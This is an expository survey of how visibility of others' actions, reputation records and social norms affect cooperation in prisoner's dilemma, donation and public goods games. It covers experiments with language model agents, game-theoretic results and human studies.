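# How visibility of other agents' actions shapes reciprocity among language model agents

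## Social dilemmas, reciprocity and what an agent can see

Reciprocity means treating others according to how they have behaved, by helping those who help and withholding help from those who do not. Economists and biologists study it with small games that pose a social dilemma, in which each party gains by not cooperating but all would be better off if all cooperated. Researchers now run the same games with language model agents. Such an agent is a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, that repeatedly chooses actions, such as whether to help or how much to pay into a common fund. The agent's only information about others is what someone has written into its input or what it can look up, so its reciprocity depends partly on what people have decided to show it.

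### Three games

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or to defect. Eichenseer and Moser (2019), in *Conditional cooperation*, use a version in which each player earns 20 points if both cooperate and 10 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 30 and the cooperator earns nothing. A player therefore earns 10 points more by defecting, whatever the other does (30 instead of 20, or 10 instead of 0), yet two defectors earn half of what two cooperators do.

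The donation game reduces the dilemma to two quantities. A donor may pay a cost *c* to give a recipient a larger benefit *b*. When both players act as donors at once, mutual cooperation gives each of them *b* − *c* and mutual defection gives each of them 0. A lone cooperator loses *c* while the partner gains *b*. *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game* (LaPorte, Hilbe and Nowak, 2023) treats this game as a special case of the prisoner's dilemma. The 20-point game above is a donation game with *c* = 10 and *b* = 20, plus 10 points that each player receives whatever the two choose. In a donation game, cooperating lowers a player's payoff by the same amount whether or not the partner cooperates, which is not true of every prisoner's dilemma and matters for the theory of reputation. Experimenters often let only one of the two players give in any round. In *Cultural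 Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), for example, agents start with 10 units and alternate between the two roles, and a recipient gets twice what the donor gives up.

The public goods game extends the problem to a group. Each player decides how many tokens to put into a shared pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool and splits it equally among all players, whoever contributed. Take ten players with ten tokens each and a pool that triples, which is how the games begin in the experiment of Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents*. A contributed token becomes three, and each of the ten players receives a tenth of that. So the token returns 0.3 to its owner and 3 to the group, and a player's earnings for the round are

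earnings = tokens kept + 0.3 × (all tokens contributed by the group)

| | Each contributor earns | Each player who keeps everything earns | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten contribute | 30 | – | 300 |
| Nine contribute, one free-rides | 27 | 37 | 280 |
| One contributes, nine free-ride | 3 | 13 | 120 |
| Nobody contributes | – | 10 | 100 |

When everyone contributes fully, a player who switches to keeping everything moves from 30 tokens to 37, because each token is worth 1 if kept and returns only 0.3 to the player if contributed. The other nine each fall from 30 to 27, losing 27 in total. Keeping everything also gains a player 7 tokens when no one else contributes, since a lone contributor ends with 3 instead of 10. In a single round, keeping everything is therefore the best choice whatever the others do. Repetition can change this under conditions specified by theory.

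How much a contribution means depends partly on whether wealth carries over between rounds and on the return per token, which is the multiplier divided by the number of players. Hu and colleagues let each agent's earnings become its stake for the next round, so a free rider among nine contributors enters round two with 37 tokens, while each contributor has 27. Ilami and Heydari (2026), in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, also use ten agents but multiply the pool by five, for a return of 0.5. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) uses groups of three and multipliers of 1.1, 2.0 and 2.9, so the return ranges from about 0.37 to about 0.97. At 0.97, a contributor loses only about 0.03 tokens for each token contributed, so high contributions are weaker evidence of a cooperative disposition than the same contributions at a return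 of 0.3.

### Kinds of player

Fischbacher, Gaechter and Fehr, in *Are People Conditionally Cooperative?*, defined conditional cooperation as a willingness to contribute more to a public good the more the other beneficiaries contribute. They measured it with the strategy method, in which the experimenter asks each player how much they would contribute for every possible average contribution by the others. If each player has 20 tokens, each gives 21 answers, one for every whole-number average from 0 to 20. The answers form a schedule, and the conditional-cooperation slope is the slope of that schedule, or how much more a player gives for each extra token the others give on average.

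Some invented schedules for a ten-token game show how the kinds differ:

| Kind of player | Gives when others average 0 | When others average 4 | When others average 10 | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Free rider | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Conditional cooperator who matches | 0 | 4 | 10 | 1 |
| Conditional cooperator who gives half | 0 | 2 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Player who gives less when others give more | 10 | 6 | 0 | −1 |

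The two-player version needs only two of these questions. Eichenseer and Moser ask the second mover in a prisoner's dilemma what it would do if the first mover had cooperated and if the first mover had defected. An altruist cooperates in both cases, and a selfish player defects in both. A conditional cooperator copies the first mover. A "mismatcher" does the opposite of the first mover, similar to the type in the last row of the table.

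The usual definition counts the half-matcher as a conditional cooperator because its slope is positive, but this is disputed. *New Categories of Conditional Contribution Strategies in the Public Goods Game* (2025) argues that someone who consistently contributes less than the others should not be called a cooperator, and relabels such players "conditional free riders". The distinction matters in practice because contributions hold steady if everyone in a group matches the previous round's average, but shrink quickly if everyone gives half of it. Ten tokens become five, then two and a half, and cooperation nearly disappears within a few rounds even though every player is responding positively to the others. The slope alone is therefore a poor guide to where a group will end up, and the level of contributions is needed too.

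The effect of visibility also depends on these distinctions. Showing free riders or unconditional cooperators what others gave does not change what they give. A conditional cooperator gives more after seeing generosity and less after seeing stinginess, so the same disclosure can raise or lower a group's contributions. A player with a negative slope gives less when others give more. Average behaviour alone is not enough to distinguish these types. An agent that gives all ten tokens in a group of full contributors could be an unconditional cooperator or a perfect matcher, and an experimenter can only tell which by making the others give less.

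### Direct and indirect reciprocity

Direct reciprocity means treating a partner according to how that partner has treated you, which requires the same two parties to meet repeatedly. The best-known example is tit-for-tat, which cooperates if and only if the partner cooperated in the previous round. A more generous variant sometimes cooperates even after the partner defects. LaPorte and colleagues write such strategies as four probabilities of cooperating, one for each outcome of the previous round: both cooperated, only the partner defected, only the player itself defected, or both defected. Tit-for-tat is (1, 0, 1, 0).

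They also single out counting strategies, which respond to how many players cooperated in the last round, regardless of who they were. With two players, using a counting strategy is a choice, because each player knows its own move and can work out the other's. In a group of ten, a player who sees only an average can't tell which of the others cooperated, so it can respond only to the overall level of cooperation. Conditional cooperation in a public goods game is therefore an imprecise form of direct reciprocity. A player who withholds tokens to punish one free rider also reduces the earnings of the eight players who contributed.

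Indirect reciprocity means treating someone according to how they have treated others, and it can work between parties who never meet twice. According to *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity*, direct reciprocity relies on individual memories of a group member, while indirect reciprocity relies on a group's collective memories. For language model agents, somebody has to build that collective memory. In the reputation condition of *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of ways to sustain cooperation, for example, each agent meets new co-players every round and receives a record of their past interactions. A designer can also reduce the record to an image score, a running count that rises when an agent cooperates and falls when it does not.

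### How an agent sees

In these experiments, an agent "sees" the past actions of others by receiving them as text, and Ilami and Heydari print the exact text they used. A fixed opening message sets out the rules and payoffs. Each round, the agent receives a block of information about other agents, its own past actions and outcomes, a question ("How many tokens do you contribute this round?") and instructions for formatting its reply. The information block lists the peers the agent can observe, identified by number, and what each of them did. If the agent can't observe any peers, the block contains only a sentence stating that no additional information is available. The rest of the template stays the same, so the researchers can attribute differences between conditions to that block.

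What an agent remembers also depends on what the program puts in its prompt. Agents in the games of Hu and colleagues get the rules, their current wealth and feedback on the previous round. Every three rounds they also write a summary of their recent reasoning, which the program inserts into later prompts. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, a donor's prompt includes the recipient's name, resources and reputation information. Agents with tools can look up information, but whoever runs the database decides what they receive.

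The designer can't fully control what agents know about each other, because agents can draw inferences. For example, an agent that knows the group's average contribution and its own can calculate the average of the others, even if the designer didn't intend it to.

### What a designer can vary

Studies most often compare showing agents a group average with showing them what named individuals did. Hu and colleagues show agents only the average contribution in their "Anonymous" condition and every individual's contribution in their "Public" one. Very different individual contributions can produce the same average. In a group of ten, the average is nine tokens if every player gives nine, but also if nine players give all ten of their tokens and one gives nothing. Agents can also be shown the actions of some individuals but not others. With ten agents there are 90 possible one-way links of the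 form "this agent sees that one", and Ilami and Heydari vary both how many links exist and how they are arranged.

A designer can show agents each other's actions, earnings or both. Ilami and Heydari never reveal a peer's payoff. Hao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, describe full observability as agents observing both each other's actions and payoffs. In a public goods game with known rules and equal stakes, an agent could work out everyone's earnings from their contributions, but seeing the earnings directly makes a different fact prominent. If nine agents give ten tokens and one gives none, a list of contributions shows who gave what, while a list of earnings shows that the one who gave none made 37 and the others 27. An agent inclined to copy success could draw different lessons from the two lists.

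Another variable is how many past rounds an agent can see, which *The Memory Curse* (2026) varies from none, to two, to many more. Tit-for-tat requires one past round, and a strategy that retaliates only after two defections in a row requires two. With a longer history, an early defection stays in the prompt for many rounds and can still give other agents a reason for mistrust long after the defector has started cooperating.

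For reputation, the main choice is between first-order and higher-order records. A first-order record lists what an agent did, but not the standing of the agents it did it to. *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (2024) gives the everyday example of a restaurant's rating, which is first-order as long as customers' ratings depend only on the restaurant's effort and current rating, not on how the customers themselves have behaved. Image scores are also first-order. If an agent has twice refused to help, a first-order record cannot show whether the agents it turned away were habitual free riders, in which case the refusals may have been deserved. A higher-order record would include how those past partners had behaved, and their partners in turn. Such a record is far harder to keep, because working out an agent's standing requires information about partners' partners "and so on ad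 infinitum" (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2019, *Simple Records Support Robust Indirect Reciprocity*). Whether cooperation can be sustained with only first-order records is one of the main questions in the theory.

Agents may also be seen by others, which gives even a selfish agent a possible motive to behave well. Experiments often change what an agent sees and whether it is seen at the same time. When Hu and colleagues switch a group from Anonymous to Public, each agent can see its peers and be seen by them, so a rise in contributions could come from reciprocity or from concern about appearances. Ilami and Heydari come closer to separating the two because their one-way links let one agent observe another without being observed in return, and their prompts don't tell an agent who is watching it.

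### Agents with different owners

A company that runs all the agents in a system can give them a common goal and write every prompt. It can't do this when its purchasing agent deals with another firm's sales agent. Each agent serves its own firm, neither firm can retrain or re-prompt the other's agent, and nobody controls what both agents see. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, argue that shaping these interactions requires systems outside the agents. These include ways to tie an agent to a legal identity, and agent IDs that carry information about a particular instance, meaning one running copy with its own user, history, tools and memory. Two copies of the same model can behave differently for different users, so a counterparty would learn little about the agent it is dealing with from a record attached only to the model's name. Whoever builds these systems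 also makes, on purpose or by default, the choices that experimenters make when they write the information block.

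## When theory says visible actions sustain cooperation

An agent that cares only about its own payoff has no reason to help a stranger unless someone will later treat it better for having helped. Game theorists have worked out fairly precisely when others will do this. It depends mostly on who learns what the agent did and whether they have any reason to act on it.

### The basic condition

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a donation game for language model agents. Donating means giving up *c* so that the recipient gets *b*. In this version, the donor in one round becomes the recipient in the next, with a new partner, and no two agents meet twice.

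The discount factor, γ, is what a payoff of 1 in the next round is worth now. It can represent impatience or, equivalently, the probability that there will be a next round. With γ = 0.9, a payoff of 3 in the next round is worth 2.7 now.

Suppose everyone sees every past action and follows the same rule, which economists call a grim trigger: help as long as nobody has ever refused, and after any refusal never help again. A donor who helps pays *c* now, receives *b* next round, pays *c* in the round after that, and so on:

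−*c* + γ*b* − γ²*c* + γ³*b* − … = (γ*b* − *c*) / (1 − γ²)

A donor who refuses gets 0 now and 0 in every later round. Helping is therefore at least as good as refusing when γ*b* ≥ *c*, or

γ ≥ *c*/*b*

With *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, the threshold for γ is one third. A helper's stream of payoffs is worth about 8.9 at γ = 0.9 and about 0.67 at γ = 0.5. At γ = 0.3 it is worth slightly less than nothing, so the donor refuses. The condition is fairly easy to meet, because if γ is the probability of another round, a value of one third means that the game lasts only 1.5 rounds on average. It gets harder to meet as the benefit shrinks towards the cost. With *b* = 1.2 and *c* = 1, agents need to expect about six rounds.

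These strategies form an equilibrium, meaning that no agent can gain by changing its own strategy alone. Zhu and colleagues use a stricter version, subgame-perfect equilibrium, which requires this to hold after every possible history and so rules out empty threats. The grim trigger meets this requirement because, once everyone else has stopped helping for good, a donor who helps only loses *c*.

### Who learns what the donor did

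Zhu and colleagues then vary who sees the donor's choice and whether the agents know when the game ends.

| Who learns what the donor did | Number of rounds | Can self-interested agents sustain helping? |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Known in advance | No |
| Only the recipient | Endless | No |
| Everyone | Endless | Yes, if γ ≥ *c*/*b* |
| The recipient, who sends everyone a message about it | Endless | Yes, if γ ≥ *c*/*b* |

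In theory, a known last round prevents cooperation even with full visibility. If the agents know that there are 20 rounds, the donor in round 20 has no future to protect, so it refuses whatever the recipient's record looks like. The donor in round 19 can predict that refusal and knows a good record won't help it, so it refuses too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Zhu and colleagues criticize *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* on these grounds, because its games have a finite horizon and cooperation in them is therefore not an equilibrium. To avoid the problem, *CoopEval* uses a biased coin flip after each round to decide whether there will be another.

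When only the recipient sees the choice, the donor always does better by refusing. Let *V* be the donor's expected payoff from the next round onwards. Helping gives −*c* + γ*V* and refusing gives γ*V*. *V* is the same in both cases because the recipient will never meet this donor again and nobody else knows what happened, so refusing is better by *c*.

Gossip can substitute for visible actions. After each meeting the recipient broadcasts a message about the donor, and future donors respond to the message as they would have responded to the action itself. This requires honest recipients. In the proof, a recipient's payoff does not depend on what it reports about someone else, so it has no incentive either to lie or to tell the truth, which is a fragile basis for a reputation system. Wolitzky (2022), in *Cooperation in Large Societies*, describes how eBay sellers retaliated against bad ratings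 with bad ratings of their own when buyers and sellers could rate each other, and how eBay moved in 2008 to a system in which only sellers receive ratings.

Records also have to stay attached to the agents that earned them. Wolitzky discusses a result by Friedman and Resnick on "cheap pseudonyms", where anyone can leave and return under a new name. A defector can then never do worse than a newcomer, so the community has to treat all newcomers, including honest ones, badly enough that starting again is unattractive.

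### Cooperation among strangers without records

The result for private monitoring seems to contradict two well-known papers. Kandori (1992) gave an example in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* of a community that sustains cooperation although each agent knows only its own experience. Ellison (1994) showed in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* that this is possible even if agents cannot recognise each other.

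Both rely on contagion. Everyone starts by cooperating, and anyone who meets a defector starts defecting against everyone. If an agent cheats one partner, that partner begins defecting and turns its later partners into defectors too, until the defection reaches agents the original cheat will meet. A patient enough agent will therefore not cheat.

Two assumptions explain the difference. Kandori and Ellison study a fixed, finite population that keeps mixing at random, so the consequences of cheating eventually reach the cheater. In Zhu and colleagues' game, no pair meets twice and play never ends, which, taken literally, requires an endless supply of new partners. Their proof also assumes that other agents' strategies depend only on public information. This rules out contagion, in which an agent that has just been refused retaliates against its next partner. Dropping only this second assumption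 would not restore cooperation. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2021), in *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies*, note that personal experience cannot sustain cooperation in an infinite population, or in a finite one that is large relative to the players' patience.

Camera and Gioffré (2014), in *A Tractable Analysis of Contagious Equilibria*, point out that the number of defectors can at most double each round when players see only their own partner's action. Going from one defector to 100 therefore takes at least seven rounds, and reaching a million takes at least 20. It takes longer in practice because defectors also meet each other. Their model also lets each player see the actions of other randomly chosen players, from none to all of them. The more actions players see, the faster defection spreads as punishment.

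Greater visibility makes cheating less attractive, but it also makes mistakes more damaging. If 100 agents all follow the unforgiving version of the rule and all see everything, a single accidental defection ends cooperation in the next round. Ellison's modified strategies allow cooperation to restart, and they survive small amounts of noise. Wolitzky adds that this robustness holds for a fixed population as errors become very rare, but fails if the population grows while the expected number of errors per round stays the same.

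Players who always defect do more damage to cooperation than occasional errors. Wolitzky reports a result from work with Sugaya in which each player has a small, independent chance of being committed to always defecting. In a large enough anonymous population, average payoffs are then close to those of universal defection, however patient the players are. This happens because nobody knows exactly how many committed defectors there are, so one more defector barely changes what anyone observes, and a rational player can also defect almost unnoticed.

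Letting players recognise each other sustains cooperation only if each pair meets often. Otherwise players need information that grows with the size of the population. Showing each player the latest actions of ten randomly chosen others is not enough in a large group, because ten observations give too little information about thousands of agents. Gossip can be enough, since a partner can pass on an opinion about every other member. Showing a group only its average creates a similar problem. If 100 agents each accidentally fail to contribute 10 percent of the time, there are about 10 failures per round, give or take 3, so the average does not reveal one deliberate free rider.

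These negative results apply only to information that does not depend on whom a player meets next. A signal about the particular agent a player is about to meet can support cooperation even in an infinite population. A short record of that agent, shown just before the two meet, can therefore support cooperation when a much larger amount of general information cannot. Most reputation systems work this way.

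### Image scores and the cost of punishing

Nowak and Sigmund's image score is the simplest such record. *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* describes their model, in which helping raises the score by one point, refusing lowers it by one point, and donors help only recipients with a positive score.

How widely known do scores have to be? Let *q* be the probability that a donor knows the recipient's score, and suppose donors help when they don't know it. Over one turn as donor and one as recipient, an agent that helps those in good standing earns *b* − *c*. An agent that never helps receives *b* only from donors who don't know its score, so it earns (1 − *q*)*b*. Helping does better when

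*q* > *c*/*b*

which is Nowak and Sigmund's condition. With *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, helpers earn 2. Defectors earn 1.5 if half of donors know their score, and 2.4 if only a fifth do.

This condition has the same form as the one on the discount factor, and the two combine. In the alternating game, an agent that always helps does better than one that never helps when γ*q* > *c*/*b*. Donors need to know the score at least 37 percent of the time at γ = 0.9 and two thirds of the time at γ = 0.5. Incomplete records therefore do the most harm when agents expect few further rounds.

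The condition shows that helpers outperform defectors if donors refuse to help defectors, but not that donors would want to refuse. An image score is a first-order record, so a donor loses a point for refusing a defector just as it would for refusing a cooperator. Refusing saves *c* today but puts future help at risk. Under a strict rule in which one refusal ruins a record for good, with *b* = 3, *c* = 1 and γ = 0.9, a donor facing a defector gets about 8.9 from helping and 0 from refusing. It therefore helps, as would any other donor in its position, and defectors go unpunished. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026) accordingly describes image scoring as evolutionarily unstable.

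The gossip proof of Zhu and colleagues seems to have this gap too. In it, donors help anyone who has never been labelled a defector and refuse everyone else, while recipients truthfully report "cooperate" or "defect". Zhu and colleagues check that a donor with a clean record has an incentive to help a recipient with a clean record, but not that the donor has an incentive to refuse a recipient marked as a defector, since refusing would get the donor marked too. The problem looks fixable as long as marked agents are rare, because the log also identifies who sent each message. Agents can therefore work out whom the donor refused and excuse refusals of marked recipients, but they are then using a higher-order record.

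### The leading eight

Biologists formalised such excuses as social norms, which are rules for updating a reputation. In the standard version everyone is either good or bad. A norm can take into account the donor's action, the recipient's reputation and the donor's own previous reputation. That gives eight possible situations and, since each can lead to a good or a bad reputation, 256 possible norms. Ohtsuki and Iwasa identified eight of them, now known as the leading eight, that keep cooperation high and resist invasion by defectors. They agree on five of the eight situations:

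| Donor's standing | Recipient's standing | New standing if donor helps | New standing if donor refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | Good | Bad |
| Good | Bad | Norms differ | **Good** |
| Bad | Good | Good | Bad |
| Bad | Bad | Norms differ | Norms differ |

The entry in bold fixes this by letting a good donor stay good when it refuses to help a bad recipient. The donor therefore saves *c* by punishing a defector and loses nothing later. A bad agent can also become good again by helping a good one.

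The three open entries allow stricter and more lenient norms. Under "simple standing", refusing a good recipient is the only way to get a bad reputation. "Stern judging" also gives a bad reputation to anyone who helps a bad recipient. Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006) found in *Stern-Judging* that this norm emerges in a model of competing groups.

Cooperation is harder to sustain in groups than in pairs because a player in a public goods game cannot help the good members while refusing the bad ones. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) finds 128 norms that sustain high cooperation in three-player games, even when the multiplier is low. It summarises their shared rule as "all good, help; one bad, halt". A player in good standing contributes if both others are good and withholds if exactly one of them is bad. The most stable norms stop free riding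 as soon as it appears.

This strictness can be risky. With two players, reputations under a given norm recover from any starting point. In the three-player game, 12 of the 128 norms have a tipping point. If too many players start with bad reputations, they can't find the all-good groups in which they could regain good ones, and the population gets stuck with almost everyone having a bad reputation.

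### When observers disagree

The leading eight assume that everyone agrees on who is good. *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) dropped this assumption and let each player keep a private opinion of every other player, with occasional errors of perception. Most of the leading eight were then no longer stable, and even when one did evolve, cooperation could fall considerably.

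Suppose Ann and Ben both watch Carl refuse to help Dana. Ann thinks Dana is good, but Ben thinks Dana is bad because he once misread something Dana did. Under stern judging, Ann now considers Carl bad and Ben considers Carl good, although both saw the refusal correctly. When Ann later refuses to help Carl, Ben will think worse of Ann. One mistake about Dana has led to disagreements about Carl and Ann, which will lead to more. Image scores have this problem less because they judge an action without considering the recipient's reputation, but for the same reason they can't distinguish justified punishment from other refusals to help.

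A shared log prevents this kind of drift, as long as everyone reads the same entries and applies the same norm. The log can still contain errors, but everyone shares them. *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* explores another possible remedy, replacing the labels good and bad with finer scores so that one misread action need not reverse an opinion.

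### When a list of actions is enough

Higher-order records are hard to keep, so it would be useful to know when agents can do without them. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2021) argue in *Indirect reciprocity with simple records* that image scoring fails to give robust incentives, and that models based on standing are not robust in the information they need.

In the prisoner's dilemma, let *g* be what a player gains by defecting against a cooperator, and let *l* be what a player loses by cooperating with a defector instead of defecting too. A first-order record is enough to sustain cooperation only if *g* is smaller than *l*. With such a record, the future reward for cooperating is the same whoever the partner was. That reward has to be larger than *g*, or players will defect against cooperators. It also has to be smaller than *l*, or players will protect their records by cooperating with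 defectors instead of punishing them.

In the 20-point game of Eichenseer and Moser, *g* and *l* are both 10, so no future reward can be larger than *g* and smaller than *l*. If the payoff for cheating a cooperator were 25 instead of 30, *g* would be 5, and a future reward worth 7 points would deter cheating while leaving players willing to punish. Every donation game has *g* = *l* = *c*, so the most common test of reputation is exactly at the boundary where such a reward stops being possible.

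Cooperation on the boundary is possible, but only if agents are indifferent between cooperating and defecting. *Community enforcement when players observe partners' past play* (Takahashi, 2010) constructs equilibria of this kind, in which players see only what their partner did in the past. The same approach works in the alternating donation game. Suppose *b* = 3, *c* = 1 and γ = 0.9, and donors always help a recipient who helped last time but help one who refused only 63 percent of the time. Refusing saves 1 now but lowers the chance of receiving 3 next round by 37 percentage points, a loss of 0.9 × 0.37 × 3, or about 1. Agents therefore do equally well by helping or refusing, so they have no incentive to deviate from the rule.

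Takahashi found these equilibria robust to noise in actions and records, but Wolitzky cites later work by Heller and Mohlin showing that they are fragile in one sense. It seems reasonable to be wary of relying on them in practice, since no agent has a positive reason to do its part.

Clark and colleagues' work on record-keeping therefore considers only strict equilibria, in which every player strictly prefers to follow its strategy. It also allows for errors and for players entering and leaving. Cooperation then requires *g* to be below *l*, but that is not always enough. Full cooperation is possible if the gap is large enough, or if there is any gap and the gain from cheating is small. Otherwise, no cooperation is possible. When the gain from cheating is large, cooperation also requires some "supercooperators", players with records at which they are supposed to cooperate even with a partner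 who is about to defect. Without them, too many players would end up with permanently bad records.

There are two ways around the restriction. One is to also record what each past partner did in the same encounter. Clark and colleagues show that this is enough, without the partner's own history. If both players defected, the record suggests punishment, and if only one did, it suggests cheating. This works in a prisoner's dilemma, where both players act, but in a donation game the recipient does nothing, so the record has to include the recipient's earlier standing.

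The other is to let agents walk away. A refusal in the donation game is ambiguous because it can be either cheating or punishment. If agents can walk away from a bad partner but would rather trade with one who will cooperate, they have no selfish reason to walk away from a good partner, so the record can ignore exits and count only cheating. Wolitzky describes cooperation with first-order records as much more robust in such games, which may be part of the reason simple seller ratings can work.

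These results assume that agents cannot tamper with the log. *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* lets players erase entries, and its conclusions about which payoffs favour cooperation contrast with those for permanent first-order records.

### When more information does harm

So far more visibility has mostly helped, but economists have long known that it can make everyone worse off. Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information and the Reward to Inventive Activity*, gave the classic argument, which concerns insurance. Suppose two farmers know that one of their fields will yield 100 and the other nothing, and either field is equally likely to be the good one. They can agree to split the harvest, which guarantees each of them 50. But if someone publishes an accurate forecast before they sign, the lucky farmer will refuse. Before the forecast comes out, each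 farmer therefore faces an even gamble between 100 and nothing instead of a sure 50, and if they dislike risk, both would prefer to have no forecast.

*Social Value of Public Information* (Morris and Shin, 2002) describes a different mechanism. People in its model want their actions to match both the facts and each other's actions. They rely too heavily on a public announcement because each knows the others have heard it. If they already have good private information, a noisy announcement can lead them all away from the truth.

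Neither argument is about reciprocity. A closer case is the lending model of Bhaskar and Thomas, which Wolitzky summarises. Lenders see whether a borrower repaid in each of the last *T* periods and are supposed to refuse anyone with a default. If a borrower's only default is exactly *T* periods old, it will drop off the record after this period. That borrower has as much to lose from a new default as someone with a clean history, so lenders are willing to lend. Punishment therefore lasts only *T* − 1 periods. The same reasoning then applies to defaults that are *T* − 1 periods old, and so on until there is no punishment left. Cooperation returns if lenders learn only whether there was any default in the last *T* periods. They can no longer pick out the borrowers whose punishment is about to end, so they refuse everyone with a default on record.

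Sugaya and Wolitzky (2018), in *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels*, study firms that have agreed to stay out of each other's home markets. Seeing rivals' prices and sales helps the firms catch cheats, but it also lets each firm see when invading a rival's market would be most profitable. Under some conditions the second effect is larger, and the cartel earns more when its members see less. A designer acting for customers, who want the cooperation to fail, therefore cannot assume that hiding data from the firms will help.

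### Universal defection remains an equilibrium

CoopEval combines several of the positive results in one theorem. The theorem covers any game with an equilibrium that is worse for every player than some other combination of actions, as mutual defection is worse than mutual cooperation. Players can reach the better payoffs in a subgame-perfect equilibrium if another round is likely enough and they play repeatedly, either with the same partners or with changing partners and higher-order records. Mediators who act on the players' behalf and binding contracts about payments also make the better payoffs reachable. For first-order records, CoopEval establishes only the weaker kind of equilibrium, in which players may make threats they would not carry out.

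The theorem does not rule out equilibria without cooperation. If nobody ever helps, whatever the recipient's record, then helping costs *c* and brings no return, so each agent does best by refusing, even when public records are perfect and agents are arbitrarily patient. Zhu and colleagues make the same observation about their gossip game, where recipients can also wreck cooperation by sending untruthful messages. Wei and colleagues find that always defecting is stable under every norm in their model. Agents therefore need to expect others to use the records to reward help, in addition to having the records.

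Agents may also fail to find a good strategy when one exists. Lin and colleagues placed a single learning agent among others that already followed a working norm, so it only had to adapt. With several standard learning algorithms, the agent learned to treat everyone the same, regardless of reputation. Their proposed method, which traces how each action affects the agent's later reputation and rewards, reached 99 percent of the full-cooperation benchmark in the same kind of environment.

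The theory also assumes that agents maximise a known payoff, which may not be true of language models, or of agents that copy each other as in Ilami and Heydari's imitation model. Even people paid according to their results do not reliably behave as the theory predicts. *Observability of Partners' Past Play and Cooperation* (Kamei, Kobayashi and Tse, 2021) reports that showing players their partners' past play may not raise cooperation by itself. In CoopEval's experiments, mechanisms that the theorem treats as equally capable of sustaining cooperation produced very different amounts of it.

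## What experiments with people found

People who play public goods games usually start by contributing much more than a purely self-interested player would, then contribute less as the rounds go by. *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding* (Fischbacher and Gächter, 2009) lists more than twenty earlier experiments with this pattern. Conditional cooperation could explain both the high start and the decline, because conditional cooperators give when they expect others to give and cut back after others give less than they expected.

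### How many people cooperate conditionally

Fischbacher and colleagues put 44 Zurich students into groups of four, gave each of them 20 tokens and set the return per token at 0.4. The students knew they would play only once, so nobody could gain by building a reputation or encouraging others to give more later.

Each student chose a single unconditional contribution and also filled in a schedule with the strategy method. A die roll then picked one member of each group whose schedule would count, while the other three made their unconditional contributions, so everyone had a reason to take both tasks seriously. For example, if those three gave 4, 6 and 8 tokens and the fourth player's schedule listed 5 for an average of 6, the fourth player gave 5. The pool then held 23 tokens, and that player earned 15 + 0.4 × 23 = 24.2. Someone who cared only about money should have written 0 in all 21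 boxes of the schedule.

Thirteen of the 44 students gave nothing, however much the others gave. Another 22 gave more when others gave more, but only four of them matched the others exactly. Only about 12 percent of these 22 students' answers were above the others' average, so Fischbacher and colleagues describe typical behaviour as conditional cooperation with a self-serving bias. Six students had hump-shaped schedules, roughly matching the others up to 10 tokens and then giving less as the others gave more.

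Later experiments found similar shares with larger samples. In *Conditional cooperation: review and refinement*, Thöni and Volk (2018) pooled 17 replications with more than 7,000 individual observations. Researchers had not always sorted schedules by the same criteria, so Thöni and Volk re-sorted everyone under stricter definitions. Conditional cooperation was still the most common pattern. Free riding was frequent, while people who gave a substantial amount whatever the others did were very rare. *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference* (2022) reports a pooled share of 62 percent for conditional cooperators and a higher share in its own sample of 845.

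| Experiment | People | Conditional cooperators | Free riders | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fischbacher and colleagues | 44 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Fischbacher and Gächter | 140 | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Thöni and Volk, pooled | Over 7,000 | 62% | – | – |
| *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference* | 845 | 76% | 10% | 15% |

The definitions differ slightly between rows, so some of the rise from 50 to 76 percent may come from how participants were sorted. But free riders don't outnumber conditional cooperators in any row.

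The slope of these schedules helps show why people give, as well as how much. *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games* points out that theories in which people give out of altruism, or because giving feels good, predict the same contribution however much the others give. Those theories can explain why people contribute, but not why they contribute more when others give more.

### Why contributions decline

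A simple rule shows how conditional cooperation can produce a decline without anyone changing their attitude. Suppose every member of a group uses the same schedule and expects others to repeat what they did last round:

contribution = *a* + *s* × (others' average in the last round)

Here *a* is what a player gives when the others give nothing, and *s* is the conditional-cooperation slope. Contributions stop changing when a group gives exactly what it gave the round before. Calling that level *x*, *x* = *a* + *sx*, so

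*x* = *a* / (1 − *s*)

With *a* = 1 and *s* = 0.6, the resting point is 1/0.4 = 2.5 tokens. A group that starts at 10 gives 7 in the next round, then 5.2, then 4.12, with the distance to 2.5 shrinking by 40 percent each round. A group that starts at 0 climbs to 2.5, so the starting point affects only how long the group takes to get there. A one-off appeal that gets everyone to give generously in round one therefore has no lasting effect under this rule. A higher slope does have a lasting effect, because it raises the resting point to 5 tokens at *s* = 0.8 and 10 at *s* = 0.9.

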